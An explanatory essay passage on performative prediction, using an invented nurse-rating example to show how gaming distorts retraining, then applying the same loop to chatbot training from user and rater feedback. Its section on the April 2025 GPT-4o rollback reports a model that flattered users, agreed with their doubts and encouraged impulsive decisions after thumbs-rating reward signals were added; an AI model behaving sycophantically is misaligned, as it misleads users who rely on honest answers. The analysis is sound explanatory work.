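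*D*(θ) can describe almost any reaction, including the exaggerations in strategic classification, as long as the same model always produces the same data. Nurses who lost colleagues to a harsh rating system may distrust a mild one that replaces it, but *D*(θ) depends only on the current model, so it leaves out the effect of the harsh one. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes later versions of the theory in which the data also depends on the previous round's data.

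Retraining works as follows. The developer deploys a model, collects the data it provokes, and fits a new model to that data by minimising the average *loss*, a numerical penalty for wrong predictions. The developer then deploys the new model and repeats the process. In symbols,

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from *D*(θₜ).

Retraining therefore fits each model to people's reactions to the previous one. A *stable point* is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it is already the best fit to the data people produce in response to it.

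### A worked example

Suppose that each nurse in the invented hospital writes a yearly account of how safely her shifts went, and software turns it into a number *x*, measured from the hospital's average. The number has two parts:

*x* = *h* + *w*·*g*.

*h* is the honest part, which matches how safe her shifts really were. The rating system multiplies her number by a weight *w* to get her rating, and *g* is her tendency to game that rating. Gaming grows with the weight because a nurse gains more from exaggerating when her account counts for more, and if *w* is 0, everyone is honest.

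The example is a simple case of a model in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019). Both *h* and *g* average zero and vary independently. *g* can average zero even if every nurse exaggerates her safety, because the system can subtract any exaggeration that all nurses share. The damage comes from differences between nurses, which can make a careful, modest nurse look worse than a careless, boastful one. The variance, a measure of how widely values spread, is 1 for *h* and *c* for *g*. A larger *c* means that nurses differ more in how much they game.

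For now, assume that auditors later check the patients' charts and establish every nurse's true *h*. The developer can then compare the accounts with the truth and calculate the best weight for them by linear regression, which divides the covariance of *x* and *h* by the variance of *x*. The covariance is 1, because gaming has nothing to do with *h*, and the variance is 1 + *c*·*w*². Retraining therefore sets

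new *w* = 1/(1 + *c*·*w*²).

Once the nurses have reacted to a weight, the average squared error of their ratings is

(1 − *w*)² + *c*·*w*⁴.

The first term is the error from giving honest information too little weight, and the second is the error from gaming. A hospital that ignored the accounts and rated everyone as average would have an error of 1.

In an example where *c* = 1, the accounts written before the ratings began are honest, so the first model treats them as fully reliable and sets *w* to 1.

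| Year | Weight | Error once nurses react |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Eventually | 0.68 | 0.318 |

In the first year, the ratings are no better than they would be if the model ignored the nurses' accounts. Retraining then halves the weight on the accounts, which removes most of the error. But nurses now have less reason to exaggerate, so their accounts become more informative, and the next retraining raises the weight too far. The swings get smaller each year, and the weight settles near 0.68.

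Retraining eventually removes about two-thirds of the first year's error. The rest remains however long the hospital keeps retraining, even though its auditors supply the truth every year.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition under which retraining settles. It depends on three quantities.

*Sensitivity*, written ε, is how strongly the data reacts to the model. If the model's parameters move by one unit, the data moves by at most ε units. The distance between two sets of data is the *earth mover's distance*. If each set were a heap of soil, this would be the least work (amount of soil times distance moved) needed to turn one heap into the other. If every nurse added 2 to her number, the distance between the old and new data would be 2.

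*Strong convexity*, written γ, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards. A graph of the loss against the parameters looks like a bowl with the best model at the bottom. The smaller γ is, the flatter the bowl can be, and the further a small change in the data can move the bottom.

*Smoothness*, written β, limits how quickly the bowl's slope changes when the parameters or the data change. If β is small, a shift in the data tilts the bowl only slightly.

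Retraining converges to a single stable point, from any starting model, if

ε < γ/β.

If two models differ by a distance *d*, the data people produce in response to them differs by at most ε*d*. That difference changes the slope of the loss by at most βε*d*. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, its minimum moves by at most βε*d*/γ. So each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is below 1 when the condition holds. For example, with ε = 0.1, β = 5 and γ = 1, each round at least halves the distance, and after ten rounds less than a thousandth of it is left.

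Perdomo and colleagues also showed that each assumption is necessary, by constructing cases in which dropping one makes retraining go back and forth forever. Meeting the condition guarantees that retraining will settle even in the worst case, but a particular system can settle without meeting it. They ran a simulation based on the credit records of 18,357 people, who could alter three features, such as their number of open credit lines. Only the lowest sensitivity they tried met the condition, but retraining also settled within a few rounds at other low values. It failed to settle at high ones.

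The theorem doesn't strictly cover the hospital example, because the nurses' numbers have no upper limit and so no finite β exists. Direct calculation shows that, near the stable weight, each retraining multiplies the remaining gap by 2(1 − *w*) and moves the weight to the other side. With *c* = 1 that factor is 0.64, so the gap shrinks. The factor reaches 1 at *c* = 4, where the stable weight is 0.5.

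Above *c* = 4, the weight no longer settles. At *c* = 5, it ends up alternating between 0.72 and 0.28. The error is 1.45 in high-weight years and 0.55 in low-weight years, so in the high-weight years the hospital would do better to ignore the accounts. The nurses' tendency to game is the same throughout, but they exaggerate more in those years because their accounts count for more.

### Calming the swings

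A hospital in this position could retrain on older accounts as well as the latest ones. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that using data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge in a broader class of problems, and often faster. In the example with *c* = 5, fitting the weight to the last two years of accounts together makes it settle at 0.47.

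Slow reactions can have the same effect. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that drivers respond to a navigation app within hours, while loan applicants may take years to learn to respond to a bank's model. If each year the nurses moved only halfway towards the amount of gaming that the new weight would eventually produce, the weight at *c* = 5 would reach 0.47 by the third year and stay there.

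A supplier may also train one model for many hospitals. *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar condition for a model shared between sites, which depends on a weighted average of the sites' sensitivities. Suppose the hospital with *c* = 5 shares a model equally with one where *c* = 1. Because staff at the second hospital react less, the pair behave like a single hospital with *c* = 3, and the weight settles at 0.54. The error is then 0.30 at the second hospital and 0.63 at the first, where it would have averaged 1 if that hospital had retrained a model on its own.

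If the hospital itself is changing, for instance because it admits sicker patients, a developer who pools several years of accounts to prevent swings will be slower to notice that the wards have become more dangerous. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) studies models that face both changes they cause and changes that would have happened anyway. It replaces the single stable point with a moving one and works out when repeated retraining can keep up with it.

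### The stable point and the best model

A model can be stable without being the best one available. A stable model has the lowest error of any model on the data that results from deploying it. The best available model, which Perdomo and colleagues call *performatively optimal*, has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data that would result from deploying that model.

In the hospital with *c* = 1, the best weight is 0.59, which gives an error of 0.289, compared with 0.318 at the stable weight. The hospital's weight happened to come close in year 4, at 0.61, but retraining then moved it away.

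This happens because nurses game their accounts less under a weight of 0.59, so a regression on those accounts gives a weight of 0.74. If the nurses' accounts stayed as they were, switching to 0.74 would cut the error from 0.289 to 0.258. But once the nurses reacted to the new weight, the error would rise to 0.370. To keep the benefit of the lower weight, the hospital has to reject the switch every year, even though it looks like an improvement on all the data the hospital has.

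Frankel and Kartik proved that in their model, the best weight is always lower than a positive stable weight. They split the error into two parts. One comes from information that gaming has destroyed, which no weight can recover from the accounts. The other comes from failing to make full use of the information that survives.

| Weight | Information destroyed | Information left unused | Total error |
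|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 (stable) | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| 0.59 (best) | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |

At the stable weight, the hospital makes full use of what the accounts contain, so the second part is at its minimum, where a small change in the weight barely affects it. Lowering the weight slightly wastes almost no information and reduces gaming roughly in proportion to the change, so the designer should commit to a weight slightly below the stable one.

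The gain in this example is modest, about 9% of the error. When gaming is unrelated to true safety, the best weight is never below 79% of the stable one, however much gaming there is. The gain can be far larger if the least careful nurses are also the keenest to exaggerate. Frankel and Kartik show that in the most extreme version of that case, the stable weight is hardly better than ignoring the accounts, while the best weight gives almost perfect ratings. Because a nurse with more errors has more to hide, an employer may well be closer to that case than to one where gaming is unrelated to safety.

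Lowering the weight helps only a designer whose choice of weight affects how people behave. If a hundred hospitals hire from the same pool of nurses and judge them by the same kind of account, one hospital that lowers its weight doesn't reduce exaggeration and makes worse use of the accounts. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect competition to push everyone to the stable point, and suggest that a government might have to intervene. A supplier that sells the same rating system to most hospitals would have enough influence, but would have to explain to its customers why it uses a weight that fits their data badly.

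The advice can also reverse when gaming ability is part of what the designer wants to measure. An employer hiring salespeople, for example, may want to know how well an applicant can present a weak case. In Frankel and Kartik's model, with the settings of the hospital example, the designer should raise the weight above the stable one if gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the designer wants to measure. The designer may also want a higher weight if people respond to it with useful effort, as when a nurse double-checks every dose.

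In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, where a prediction helps to bring about its own outcome, the best model again goes further than the stable one. In a version about loans, suppose there are two groups of applicants, and each repays more often when the bank predicts that it will. With one choice of numbers, the stable model predicts repayment rates of 75% and 25%, and both predictions come true. The best model predicts 83% and 17%, while the actual rates are 77% and 23%. Its predictions are biased, but its total error is slightly lower because exaggerating the difference between the groups makes the applicants' behaviour easier to predict. "Best" in this theory means most accurate for the institution, even though the second group repays less often than under the stable model.

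If people react only weakly to a model, a stable point, where retraining no longer changes the model, is close to the best model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that when the loss is strongly convex and doesn't change too abruptly with the data, the distance between the two is at most proportional to how strongly the data shift in response to the model. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kabra and Patel later showed that retraining can settle far from the best model, or not settle at all, even when people react in quite simple ways.

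Finding the best model is also harder than finding a stable one. The hospital can check that a weight of 0.68 is stable using only the accounts nurses write under that weight, but to learn that 0.59 is better, it has to know how nurses would write under weights it has never used.

### Telling people one rule and using another

So far, the nurses have known the weight and responded to it. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues study institutions that disclose one model and use another. For example, a bank might let applicants test their details on a public credit model but use a private one to make its decisions.

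In theory, deception would solve the hospital's problem. If managers tell the nurses that their accounts won't count, everyone writes honestly. The managers can then give the accounts a weight of 1, and the error is zero. An institution with two models can always do at least as well as with one, because it can make the two identical.

Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues tested this in simulations of a company setting prices for 100 products and a bank predicting loan defaults. The deceptive institutions got higher revenue and better accuracy than honest ones using the best single model. They then penalised the gap between the two models, to represent an institution's fear of being caught. Only a strong penalty made much difference. The gap was still very large at penalties an institution would willingly accept, so the researchers argue that self-restraint doesn't protect people and regulators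 have to step in.

In the hospital example, the managers have an incentive to tell even a small lie. If they understate the weight by 0.1, the lowest error they can reach drops from 0.289 to 0.248.

These results depend on people believing the disclosed model and never discovering the other one, which is a poor assumption for a workplace. When a nurse loses her contract after writing a frank account, her colleagues will hear about it and remember it the next time managers promise that something won't count.

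The same arithmetic shows how much distrust can hurt an honest employer. Suppose the hospital uses a weight of 0.59 but the nurses believe it is 1. They exaggerate as much as if it were 1, and the error is 0.516, almost twice what it would be if they knew the true weight.

### When the reports are also the answer key

So far, auditors have told the hospital how safe each nurse's shifts really were. Few organisations have audits like these. Kehrenberg and colleagues observe that a developer with a reliable automatic way to find the true answers, or *labels*, would not need the model. The alternatives are to pay people to establish the truth or to wait, sometimes for years, to see what happens.

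A cheaper alternative is to use another report as the label. Suppose the hospital dismisses its auditors and trains the system to predict a second self-assessment, in which each nurse exaggerates exactly as she does in the first. The two assessments agree perfectly, so retraining sets the weight to 1 and leaves it there, and a test against the second self-assessment finds no errors. But at a weight of 1 with *c* = 1, the ratings are no better than rating every nurse as average.

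The hospital might instead keep some auditors and choose at random which nurses they check. If a share *q* of the labels comes from audits and the rest from self-assessments, retraining sets the weight to (1 − *q*) + *q*/(1 + *w*²), which gives these results once it settles:

| Labels from audits | Weight | Error on the hospital's test | Error against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
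| 50% | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |

As audits become rarer, test error falls but the ratings get worse. A manager who compared the rows by test error alone would abolish the audits, which would also save money.

The exact match between the two self-assessments makes this an extreme case. If nurses exaggerated differently on the two occasions, the system couldn't predict all of the second exaggeration from the first, and the test would show some error. The test misses only the exaggeration common to both. Fear of losing a contract probably causes this kind of exaggeration, since it affects whatever a nurse writes.

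Incident reports can produce the same illusion over time. Ward A in the earlier story had 40 medication errors a year. Its nurses reported 30 of them before the ratings and 15 afterwards. Suppose they report 12 the next year and 11 the year after, as the last willing nurses stop reporting, while errors stay at 40. A simple model forecasts each year's errors from the number of reports filed the year before.

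| Year of ratings | Errors | Reports | Forecast | Forecast's distance from the reports | Forecast's distance from the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 15 | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 12 | 15 | 3 | 25 |
| 3 | 40 | 11 | 12 | 1 | 28 |

The hospital can calculate the fifth column but not the sixth, because nobody has counted the errors. By the fifth column, the model has become 15 times as accurate. Reports and forecasts also barely change now, so the system appears close to a stable point. This stability shows only that the model fits the data that its own use produces, not that the data describes the ward.

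*The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately added systematic errors to a dataset's labels. When the same errors were in both the training data and the *validation* data, which developers hold back to test a model, the models appeared to perform well even with 25% of the labels wrong. Random errors would have been easier to detect, because no model can predict them and they lower the test score. A model can learn systematic errors and then score well on validation data that contains them. Because the researchers planted the errors, the experiment doesn't show how often frightened or ambitious people create them. A reward model carries the same risk when raters share a bias, because developers usually test it on more ratings, which can contain the same bias.

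In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) analyse what a developer can infer about a whole population from a sample when both react to the predictions. In the worst case, the predictions come true in the sample but become false in the population. Ward A would come close to this if managers cut its night staffing because of a low forecast. Real errors would rise, but because nurses were not reporting them, the record would still match the forecast. Rodemann and colleagues derive limits on how wrong a model can be when this happens and find, to their surprise, that retraining on distorted samples can sometimes tighten those limits. Distorted data can therefore still be useful, but using it safely requires some knowledge of how large the distortion could be.

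### Checking only the people the model suspects

Auditors who can't check everyone will be tempted to start with the nurses the system rates as least safe. This is a sensible way to find dangerous nurses if the ratings are accurate, but it is a poor test of their accuracy. A nurse who hides her errors gets a good rating, so nobody audits her, and retraining never corrects her rating.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this problem, using the example of a lender that sees repayment outcomes only for the people it lends to. When the model's threshold determines which outcomes the developer sees, retraining doesn't stabilize, and a model trained on the visible cases can end up arbitrarily far from one trained on all of them. The guarantee by Perdomo and colleagues doesn't apply here, because it assumes that each round of retraining uses everything in *D*(θ).

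The paper's remedy is to assume the worst about missing outcomes. When a person's outcome is unknown, the developer trains on an upper limit on the loss, calculated from whatever is known about how likely each outcome is. This method provably gets within a certain distance of the true stable point, and the distance shrinks as the developer sees more outcomes or knows more about the hidden ones. In the hospital, the developer would treat an unaudited good rating as possibly wrong instead of counting it as a success. But the developer needs at least a rough estimate of how many errors nurses hide, and the reports can't provide one.

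### No study of a full turn of the loop

No published study appears to follow real people through the whole loop, in which a model scores them, they change what they report, the model is retrained on those reports, and they react to the retrained model. Kehrenberg and colleagues write that they know of no dataset built by deploying a series of models and recording how people responded to each.

They give several reasons. Such a dataset would cover only the models someone had tried, which would probably not include the stable or the best ones. It would also tie later researchers to the same type of model. Collecting it could be very expensive, or unethical if the scores affected people's loans or jobs.

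Researchers therefore invent the reactions. Some use artificial data throughout, while others, including Perdomo and colleagues in the credit simulation, start with real people's records and use a formula to change them as if each person had responded to the model. Such tests can confirm that the mathematics works and show how fast retraining settles under an assumed reaction, but they can't show whether people would react that way. The hospital example has the same limit, since a slightly different rule for how gaming grows with the weight would change all the numbers.

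Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) came closest to a real test in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*. They hired people to undermine individual parts of a model and measured how much manipulation increased with pay. They then used this estimate from actual behaviour, rather than an assumed reaction, to design a model that anticipates manipulation. They also point out that manipulation can improve predictions. If the people a lender wants to find can change a certain feature more easily than other people, then a change in that feature helps identify them. In the hospital example, this would require safer nurses to be better at gaming the measure, which seems unlikely for hidden errors but possible for a test that people can study for.

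A study of the full loop would need at least two models, with the second trained on the reports that the first provoked. It would also need a measure of the truth that doesn't depend on those reports, such as a random sample of audited charts, and a comparison group that the model doesn't score. Banks and online platforms routinely retrain their models on customers' reactions and may already have much of this data, though seldom the independent measure.

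Time is another obstacle. Kehrenberg and colleagues suspect that methods like repeated retraining, which need many rounds of data, are practical only in simulation. A hospital that retrained once a year would need six years to observe the first six rows of the table for *c* = 1. By then many of its nurses would have left, and its patients and treatments would have changed for reasons unrelated to the ratings.

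## Training chatbots on feedback from users and paid raters

Chatbots go through a version of the same loop, because developers train each new model partly on people's reactions to earlier ones. In RLHF, developers use people's choices between answers to train a reward model, which then helps train the chatbot. Each choice shows only which answer a person picked, so the developer needs a rule for turning many choices into a score.

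The usual rule is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives every answer a reward, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

*P*(A over B) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ),

where *d* is A's reward minus B's. If the rewards are equal, each answer wins half the time. A difference of 1 means that A wins 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Training runs the formula backwards. If a share *p* of raters choose A, the difference that fits their choices best is

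*d* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

### When 30% of raters play safe

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her cold medicine. Answer A tells her which ingredients to look for on the packet and what to do if she finds them. Answer B tells her to ask a doctor. Of 100 raters, 70 prefer A. But the raters know that software scores their work, and 30 of the 100 choose B because it looks safer, whichever answer they prefer.

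| | Truly prefer A | Truly prefer B | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play safe and choose B | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Choose honestly | 49 | 21 | 70 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

A now gets 49 votes and B gets 51. With honest raters, the reward model would have learned a difference of 0.85 in A's favour. It learns about −0.04 instead, so B ranks higher. Only 21 people changed their vote, since the other nine cautious raters would have picked B anyway.

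The damage comes from the 30 raters all erring in the same direction. If they had been careless and picked at random, A would have received 64 votes and the difference would have been 0.58. Carelessness alone shrinks the difference but does not reverse it.

A ranking is easiest to reverse when raters' true preferences are almost evenly split. If a share *p* of raters truly prefers A, the ranking flips once more than 1 − 1/(2*p*) of all raters play safe. This threshold is 44% if 90% prefer A, 29% in the ibuprofen example, and 9% if 55% prefer A.

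Training a chatbot hard to earn reward can turn a modest change in the votes into a large change in its behaviour. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the chatbot's starting version. Under the standard penalty, training multiplies the odds of giving A rather than B by e^(*d*/β), where a smaller β means a weaker penalty and so stronger training. Suppose the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either answer. If β is 1, it ends up giving A 70% of the time after honest ratings and 49% after the distorted ones, which matches the votes. If β is 0.1, the figures are more than 99.9% and about 40%.

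The 30% figure is invented, and no published experiment appears to have measured the real share. It probably varies widely among ordinary users, paid raters, and people who want to steer the chatbot.

### What companies do with users' chats

Ordinary users give feedback through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and through their conversations, which developers can also train on. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some offered no way to opt out. The rules were also hard to find, with OpenAI's spread over at least six documents.

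In September 2025, Anthropic began asking users to opt out if they didn't want it to train on their chats. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) calls this a reversal of the company's earlier stance. Anthropic also began keeping the data of users who don't opt out for five years instead of 30 days.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. But if someone who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar rule for Claude. Anthropic stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it after separating it from the user's identity. Anthropic may also use chats that its systems flag for safety review to train the models that enforce its rules. Neither company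 uses conversations in its private mode (Temporary Chat in ChatGPT, Incognito in Claude) to improve its models.

These rules give a careful user a reason not to complain. Suppose a woman opts out, spends an hour telling ChatGPT about her divorce and then gets a cruel reply. Reporting it with the thumbs-down button would let OpenAI use the whole conversation. If she knows the rule, she may stay silent, and OpenAI loses a report about the kind of conversation in which a bad answer does the most harm. But she probably doesn't know the rule, since most participants in the consent experiments by Treiman and colleagues didn't read the notice.

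Companies also ask users to withhold some information. OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* advises people not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want anyone to review or use. Google gives Gemini users similar advice and tells them that human reviewers see some of the data. The advice is sensible for users, but following it leaves gaps in the training data.

### Context that users leave out

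A user who leaves something out of his question can get a worse answer and still rate it honestly. For example, a man asks how much paracetamol he can take but doesn't mention that he drinks heavily, which can make a normal dose dangerous. The chatbot gives him the usual limit for a healthy adult, and he clicks thumbs up. Training on this conversation rewards the chatbot for answering without asking about alcohol. A developer who reads the conversation won't notice a problem, because the question seems reasonable, the answer seems correct and the user approved of it.

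*From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), an experiment with a talking robot, comes closest to testing whether chatbot users leave out more when they expect monitoring. Participants revealed less about themselves to a version of the robot that told them more about its past conversations with other people, which the researchers had made up. Participants may have expected the robot to repeat what they said too. In interviews afterwards, one participant worried that if she complained to a chatbot about her boss, the boss could get access to what she had said. But people in both groups raised privacy concerns, and the experiment didn't isolate privacy as the cause.

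Other research finds the opposite problem. In *Disclose with Care* (2026), oversharing was common among 188 people who took part in a chatbot interview about a sensitive topic. A student interviewed for *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) had told ChatGPT about fears that would be hard to share even with a close friend. Some users may well hold back because of the rules on referring chats to the police, but this evidence suggests that people are not generally guarded with chatbots.

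Leaving things out can also be harmless. Some participants in *Disclose with Care* could edit their transcripts with an AI's help before handing them over. They removed personal details, and the researchers found no loss in data quality. Unlike the man's drinking, a name or an address rarely changes the right answer.

Users sometimes give a chatbot missing context only after it has answered, and developers have to decide whether to train on it. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) describes a method for finding feedback in ordinary conversations, such as a user rephrasing a question or pointing out a mistake. One user asked for a pasta recipe and later complained that it should have been vegan. Training on that complaint would teach the chatbot to give everyone vegan recipes, so the researchers had a second AI discard feedback that wouldn't apply to other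 people with the same question. This works because the user said what was wrong. If she had rejected the recipe without explanation, the filter couldn't have determined whether the recipe was bad or just didn't fit a diet she hadn't mentioned.

Most users give no explicit verdict, whether or not they are afraid to. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) studied about 6,300 conversations between programmers and a coding assistant and found that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were far rarer than signs of satisfaction or annoyance in what people typed. Praise is especially scarce. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), only 1.25% of users' messages contained positive feedback, since satisfied people often just leave. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that the messages that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average, possibly because some users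 were thanking the chatbot for help it should have refused to give.

### The GPT-4o rollback

Even sparse ratings can help change a chatbot noticeably. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

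OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with the update. During training, OpenAI scores answers with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

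A made-up example shows how this can happen even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 1 higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has the rest, the honest answer wins by 0.2. If the main signal's weight drops to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.1.

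OpenAI has not published the actual weights it gave to its training signals, and it changed several things at once, including how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier chats. Its account is good evidence that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the model's flattery, but it doesn't show how much.

OpenAI's tests before release failed to catch the model's flattery. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. The release process had no test for flattery, and the user trial measured the model against much the same preference that had helped to train it.

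The episode shows that when a company gives user feedback more weight, biases in that feedback can reach everyone who uses the product within days. A bias that came from fear would spread the same way. The episode isn't evidence that monitoring made users dishonest, since people who clicked thumbs up on a flattering answer presumably enjoyed it. User feedback was also among the signals that OpenAI monitored over the weekend when it realised something was wrong.

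### Raters who work under a score

A company has few ways to check the ratings of anonymous users. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that the usual tools, such as contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers, only work on raters the company hires. Those tools make paid raters more reliable in some ways, but they also give the raters an incentive to keep their scores high.

*Engineered precarities* (2026), a GIZ report for the German government that draws on more than 35 expert interviews, describes software that measures some of these workers' speed and accuracy and can monitor their keystrokes, mouse movements and webcams. Workers who miss a target can lose a bonus or have to work unpaid overtime. One interviewee described a limit of 50 seconds per task, and a participant in another discussion said that workers weren't allowed a single mistake. Some workers cheat these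 systems, including one who kept losing access to a platform and carried on under relatives' accounts.

The best figures on how raters experience their scores come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 data workers in the United States by AWU-CWA, a union at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, a campaign group. Only 14% said the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear, and 36% called them very unclear. Nearly a third had been suspended, usually without pay. The organisers recruited people through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances may be overrepresented. The sample includes content moderators and writers as well as people who rate chatbots.

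One of the workers, Krista Pawloski, said that platforms explain little about suspensions because they want to keep out scammers. This is the argument for secrecy from strategic classification, and it has the same weakness here, because honest workers who don't know the rule have to guess it. A rater who has seen colleagues lose their accounts for no stated reason could easily guess that the cautious answer is the safe choice. The ibuprofen example requires only that raters make this guess.

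Time limits have a more visible effect. More than half of the workers with a target time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately, and more than 60% skipped tasks or passed them on at least occasionally because of it. People presumably skip the long and difficult answers, which then get fewer ratings or go to raters who are willing to rush. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google used to encourage raters to skip material they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. This fills the gaps in the data, but partly with the opinions of people who would have preferred to skip the task.

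### Paying raters to agree

Scoring raters for accuracy requires reference answers to compare theirs with. The reference answer can be a fact if the question is about a sum or a date, but if the question is which of two replies is kinder, it is someone else's opinion. A former worker for Outlier, a platform for AI training work, told the survey's organisers that projects were subjective but that managers liked to call them objective. The worker also reported being an expert in business and having a non-expert mark down their work.

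Neither report describes bonuses that depend directly on agreeing with other raters, but such bonuses could reward raters for hiding their real preferences. Suppose a rater earns 50 cents whenever her choice matches a colleague's. She prefers answer A but thinks that 60% of her colleagues will pick B. She would then expect to earn an average of 20 cents for choosing A and 30 cents for choosing B. If every rater expects the others to pick B, they will all pick it, even if they all prefer A. The company would see perfect agreement and might conclude that its raters were excellent.

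The bonus does less harm to people who think their own view is typical, because their honest answer is also their best guess at what others will say. It puts pressure to answer dishonestly on people who know they are in the minority, such as a pharmacist who notices a mistake that other raters will miss. Economists have designed cleverer payment schemes, known as peer prediction, to deal with this problem.

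Not every unreliable rating comes from pressure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many raters have no settled opinion to report and make one up on the spot. They examined two RLHF datasets and removed the raters whose answers were most inconsistent. This reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent raters were therefore not just adding random noise, since their answers leaned in a particular direction. (The remaining raters weren't necessarily right, so the result shows that the verdict depends on who is left in, but not which verdict to trust.)

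A researcher who found biased ratings at a company that scores its raters would have to rule out this explanation before attributing the bias to the scores. The two problems may reinforce each other, because a rater with no real preference between A and B loses nothing by choosing the one that looks safer.

Workers say that their jobs depend on opaque scores, and Goergen and colleagues found in experiments that people change how they present themselves to an AI assessor. The Bradley–Terry formula shows how a given number of changed votes would affect a reward model. But nobody appears to have measured how many of paid raters' votes change because of the scores. A company could find out fairly cheaply by telling a random half of its raters that software will score their choices, training one reward model on each half's choices, and comparing the two models.

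### Raters with an agenda

Some people would give false ratings even if nobody watched them, because they want to influence how the finished chatbot behaves. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study raters who are willing to lie for this reason in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A training method is *strategyproof* if no rater can do better by lying, whatever the other raters do.

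Their simplest example has two raters, here called Dana and Eli. Dana cares only about how detailed an answer is, and Eli only about how cautious it is. Answer A scores 0.5 on both. Answer B scores 0.75 for detail and 0 for caution. The developer adds up the raters' values and trains the chatbot to give the answer with the higher total.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's true value | 0.5 | 0.75 |
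| Eli's true value | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Value Dana reports if she pretends to hate caution | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after Dana's false report | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If Dana and Eli are both honest, the chatbot gives answer A. If Dana pretends that she dislikes caution as much as she likes detail, the chatbot gives her favourite, B, and Eli gets nothing.

A single dishonest rater can do far more damage than this. Suppose nine raters want correct answers, and a tenth only wants the chatbot to mention his football team. The only answer that mentions the team is wrong, but it also rhymes. None of the raters cares about rhyme, but the tenth claims to want it slightly more than the other nine together want correctness. The chatbot then learns to give that answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, one such rater can make an existing training method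 almost worthless to the group.

The researchers prove that with *k* raters, any strategyproof method can do *k* times worse than the best chatbot for the group, however much data the method has. The proof treats the chatbot's possible answers as candidates in an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Under that theorem, if a voting rule can elect at least three candidates and nobody can gain by lying, one voter must be a dictator, who alone decides the winner. Suppose there are ten raters, and the dictator's favourite answer is worth 1 to her and nothing to the other nine. Her second choice is worth almost 1 to her and 1 to each of the others. The dictator gets her favourite, with a total value of 1, although her second choice would have been worth nearly 10 to the group.

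This is a worst case, and people who rate chatbots usually agree more than that. To get a better guarantee, Kleine Buening and colleagues add assumptions and propose a method that uses medians:

1. Estimate from each rater's choices how much weight she gives to every trait, such as detail or caution.
2. Work out a range of uncertainty around each estimate.
3. For every trait, take the median weight across the raters.
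4. Choose the behaviour that scores best under the least favourable medians that the ranges allow.

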